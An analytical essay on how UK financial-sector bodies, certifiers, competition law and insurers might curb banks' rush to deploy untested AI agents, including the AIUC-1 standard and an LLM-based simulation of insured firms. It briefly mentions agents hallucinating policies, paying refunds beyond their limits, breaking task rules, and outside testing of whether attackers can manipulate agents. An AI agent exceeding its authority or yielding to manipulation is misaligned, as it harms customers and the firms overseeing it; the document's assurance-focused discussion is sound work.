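The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) is a partnership between the Bank of England and UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. It works to keep financial services running through cyberattacks and other disruptions. In 2024 it created an AI Taskforce over concerns that rapid adoption of generative AI was creating risks for the whole sector, according to UK Finance's *AI Baseline Guidance Review* (2025). Experts from member firms reviewed existing guidance and wrote a summary of good practice, which CMORG published in May 2025. UK Finance, the City of London Corporation and FS-ISAC, a nonprofit through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, helped write it.

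The guidance thus came largely from the firms that would use it. They knew which controls were practical, but they also had reason to avoid expensive ones.

*CMORG delivers a guide to managing Gen-AI risk in financial services*, by the lawyer Kerry Berchem, lists the guide's main recommendations. A firm should agree on its risk appetite for generative AI, update its governance to match, control access to data, test and monitor its systems, and train its staff. These steps are sensible, but they don't set a minimum amount of testing, so a bank could take all of them whether it tested its complaints agent on 300 cases or 3,000.

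Jana Mackintosh, a managing director at UK Finance, said that firms could "adapt this resource to their risk appetite", according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025). This flexibility suits an industry that includes both global banks and small insurers. But a bank under pressure from a rival can also raise its risk appetite and then adapt the guidance to fit.

CMORG announced no inspections, certificates or penalties with the guidance, so a firm that ignores it loses nothing directly. But the Bank of England co-chairs CMORG, and its supervisors could ask a bank why it had departed from what its own industry considers good practice.

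CMORG's Shared Responsibility Model followed in October 2025. Breeden described it as an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI suppliers and financial firms. Under this kind of arrangement, a supplier might protect the AI model and the servers it runs on, while the bank decides which accounts an agent can reach. Most UK firms in the regulators' 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about safety, so dividing the duties could reveal checks that nobody was doing. But it doesn't establish how much checking is enough before launch, only who should do it.

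CMORG has been more specific about defending against cyberattacks. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that in June 2026 CMORG indicated firms may need to fix security flaws within days rather than weeks, because AI helps attackers exploit them faster. Agreement is easier here because a bank benefits from fixing its own flaws quickly whatever its rivals do, whereas a bank that tests an agent for three more months may lose customers.

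The United States has a more detailed equivalent, with 230 controls for financial firms that use AI. It is also voluntary, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Plans for an independent check

In October 2025 a working group of the Bank of England's AI Consortium identified a need for outside assurance and minimum standards (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025). The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) took up the idea in July 2026, recommending that the industry explore a voluntary scheme, possibly with CMORG's support, in which independent assessors would evaluate AI suppliers against agreed standards. Regulators might then accept a certificate as evidence that a bank had done basic checks on a supplier. The trade body techUK called the proposal "genuinely new ground" in *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and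 the Mansion House Agenda 2026*.

Suppliers without a certificate would be at a disadvantage under this scheme, because banks would have to do more work before buying from them. But the government mainly wanted to speed up adoption by sparing banks from repeating one another's checks. This could still reduce the pressure to deploy too early, because a careful bank could finish its own tests sooner.

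The assessors would examine suppliers and their products, and each bank would remain responsible for how it used those products. A certified model can still do harm if a bank gives it access to the wrong accounts. The government rated the proposal a medium priority.

It gave the same rating to a shared record of AI incidents and near misses that would not identify the firms involved. A bank could use such a record to choose what to test, but not to find out whether a particular rival was testing.

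### A certificate for AI agents

One existing certificate, AIUC-1, does specify tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents in any industry. More than 100 security executives at large US companies contributed to the standard, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Its July 2026 requirements, which AIUC supplied with its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB, include five kinds of test that outside experts must repeat at least every three months. The examples below apply these tests to a bank's complaints agent.

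| What the experts test for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | The agent insults a customer |
| Output outside its purpose | It gives medical advice |
| Hallucinations (invented information) | It cites a refund policy that does not exist |
| Unauthorised use of tools | It pays a refund above its limit |
| Other risks that the customer has named | It reveals that an account is under investigation |

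Outside experts must also test whether attackers can manipulate the agent, and the company must do its own testing before launch. This resembles the agreement with a deposit much more than CMORG's guidance does, because outsiders do the checking and a supplier that fails can lose its certificate.

However, the requirements set no minimum number of cases and no maximum error rate. AIUC told the FSB that the financial institution, rather than the assessor, decides whether an agent is within its risk appetite. If a test shows that a bank's agent pays one wrong refund in every 100 cases, the bank can still raise its limit and launch the agent without delay.

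Quarterly testing also means that if a supplier replaces the model behind an agent the day after a test, the new version could run for nearly three months before outsiders examine it. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after any important change to its model, tools or permissions, and that they test the agent as they have configured it rather than rely on a certificate for the model.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises a more basic objection in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Outside firms such as Schellman and BSI audit a supplier's policies and controls, but AIUC accredits these auditors, and the supplier chooses both its auditor and which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies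 before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose securities they rated.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the securities they rated. But this holds only if AIUC bears enough of the losses, soon enough to influence its certification decisions. Certification fees arrive every year, while a serious failure may take several years to happen. Rajan described the same incentive among investment managers. AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence".

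The certificate also has little effect unless buyers insist on it. Any bank can refuse uncertified agents on its own, but an agreement among twenty banks to refuse them could break competition law.

### Agreeing on a test and agreeing on a date

UK law prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, with some exceptions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, explains in *Collaborating with other businesses* that many collaborations do not limit competition and are therefore allowed. One that does may still be exempt if it brings enough efficiencies.

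This law treats a shared test very differently from a joint delay. If twenty banks agree to test any complaints agent on 3,000 cases before launch, a bank that finishes testing in January can launch in January, so the banks still compete to build a good agent quickly. If they agree instead that none of them will launch before June, that bank has to hold back a working product for five months, and its customers gain nothing from the wait.

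To qualify for an exemption under the Competition Act 1998, an agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. A shared test could meet these conditions if it prevented harm to customers. Firms that agreed to a joint delay would struggle to show that the delay was indispensable, because a test would protect customers while restricting competition less.

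Regulators have punished agreements on timing before. In 2016 the European Commission fined several truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for a cartel that coordinated prices and the timing of new emissions technology. The case shows why a bank's lawyers would object to a meeting at which competitors compared launch dates. It does not settle how a court would treat banks that agreed to delay an untested agent, because the truck makers were not delaying a dangerous product.

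Some firms might delay deployment if they knew their rivals would too. The simplest way for them to assure each other is to share their plans, but exchanging future commercial plans is legally risky. It would be safer for each firm to publish the test it intends to apply and have an independent body confirm that it has done so.

A test can also serve as a disguised delay or keep out smaller competitors. If the standard required 300,000 cases at ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 30 years. A large bank could assign 60 reviewers and finish in about half a year, while a small bank might have to give up. A standard is easier to defend if small firms help write it, the number of cases depends on the harm an agent could do, and each bank remains free not to use it. But that freedom also makes the standard easier to ignore when a rival launches.

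A binding rule would avoid this conflict. According to the CMA's full guidance on agreements between competitors, the prohibition generally does not cover conduct required by law. If a supervisor wrote a minimum test into its rules, banks could all apply it without agreeing among themselves. CMORG's guidance is not binding, even though the Bank of England helps to run the group.

US firms have had less official advice to rely on. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and later extended the deadline to May 21, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

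An article in the legal publication Lawfare proposes ways to protect cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Congress could create an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The antitrust agencies could also announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. The article mainly concerns AI developers, but firms that deploy AI agents could use the same protection to design a test together. An exemption for research would not necessarily cover an agreement to postpone a launch.

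### Insurance and the cost of hurrying

An insurer that asks every customer for test results in effect applies a common standard, and the firms don't need to agree with each other because each signs its own contract. Whether this discourages early deployment depends on how the insurer sets its prices. The table uses the original race, in which deploying early wins business worth 5 and carries an expected failure cost of 3.

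| Insurance terms | Extra cost of deploying early | Net gain from deploying early |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 3 | 2 |
| Full cover, same premium for every firm | 0 | 5 |
| Full cover, premium 3 higher without testing | 3 | 2 |
| Full cover, premium 5.5 higher without testing | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Insurance that ignores testing worsens the race to deploy AI agents early, because the insurer pays for the failures while the firm keeps the business it has won. A premium that exactly reflects the risk only returns the firm to the incentive it had without insurance. To stop the race, an insurer has to charge a firm that hasn't tested its agents more than its expected losses, or refuse to cover it when customers or lenders require insurance.

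An accurate premium can still help a firm that has misjudged its risk. Suppose a bank estimates an agent's expected failure cost at 1, and an insurer quotes a premium of 3. The quote is harder to dismiss than a warning from the bank's own risk staff, because the insurer will lose money if its estimate is wrong.

Insurance can also help where firms escape part of the cost by failing together. In the earlier example, the business at stake was worth 2, and each firm's cost fell from 3 to 1 if both failed, with other people bearing the rest. Suppose the law made each firm liable for all the harm it caused, and insurers charged a premium of 3 to any firm that deployed. If its rival waited, a firm would then earn 9 by deploying and 10 by waiting. If its rival deployed, it would earn 7 by deploying and 8 by waiting, so both firms would wait. A large bank could avoid the premium by going without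 insurance, so insurance would probably have to be compulsory.

Shared models make such insurance hard to provide. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the failures are independent, $50 million covers the claims in all but about one year in 1,900. If the firms all use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs twenty times the reserves. The bond insurers that protected some of UBS's CDOs were also vulnerable to many claims arriving at once.

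Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage, and claims such as defamation, so a bank whose agent paid wrong refunds would seldom have relied on it. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, which matter more to banks.

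Each insurer decides whether to add these exclusions, so their availability does not show how many firms have lost cover. A firm that has lost cover must again pay the failure cost that its insurer used to pay. In the example, this lowers the firm's gain from deploying early from 5 to 2, so it has more reason to test but still deploys early. An exclusion also produces no information about testing, whereas an insurer would collect such information before agreeing to cover an agent.

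### A simulation of insured firms

Researchers have begun to study these effects by simulating firms with language models. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) simulated 300 firms in 11 sectors over 300 days. The firms could do without AI, buy it from one of four suppliers, or buy it with insurance. Four private insurers and a backstop fund offered the cover. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions and negotiated for them.

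The simulated losses were based partly on real agent behaviour. An AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated test environment. A program checked whether the agent had completed each task and whether it had broken any rules, and the researchers converted the results into financial losses. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

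With insurance, 84 percent of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75 percent without it, a difference of about 28 firms out of 300. Total bankruptcies over three runs fell from 13 to 4. Yuan and colleagues conclude that insurance speeds up adoption while making firms more financially secure.

They wanted to help hesitant firms adopt AI, so they count higher adoption as a success. For firms tempted to deploy too early, the same result could be a warning, since insurance reduced what a failure cost them and more went ahead. Fewer bankruptcies also do not mean fewer failures, because an insurance payout can help a firm survive a failure.

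The simulation cannot show whether insured firms would become less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard, because Yuan and colleagues held this effect constant, along with the tendency of riskier firms to buy more insurance. To study early deployment, they would have to let each firm choose how long to test and compare insurers that could see the tests with insurers that could not.

The researchers drew on the theory of informational cascades and gave the simulated firms different sensitivities to risk and to their peers' choices. A cautious firm may therefore adopt AI because its peers have. This is weak evidence that a real firm would do the same, since the researchers built peer influence into the simulation.

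Using a language model raises further doubts. One model decided for all 300 firms, so its quirks could affect every firm in the same way. It may also have repeated what its training text said about how economists expect firms to behave. And none of the simulated firms had a chief risk officer whom a business manager could overrule, although such overruling was central to what happened at Countrywide and Fannie Mae. Insurers' records would provide better evidence. If an insurer began to charge more for untested agents, researchers could compare its customers' testing times before and after the change with those of similar firms that used other insurers.
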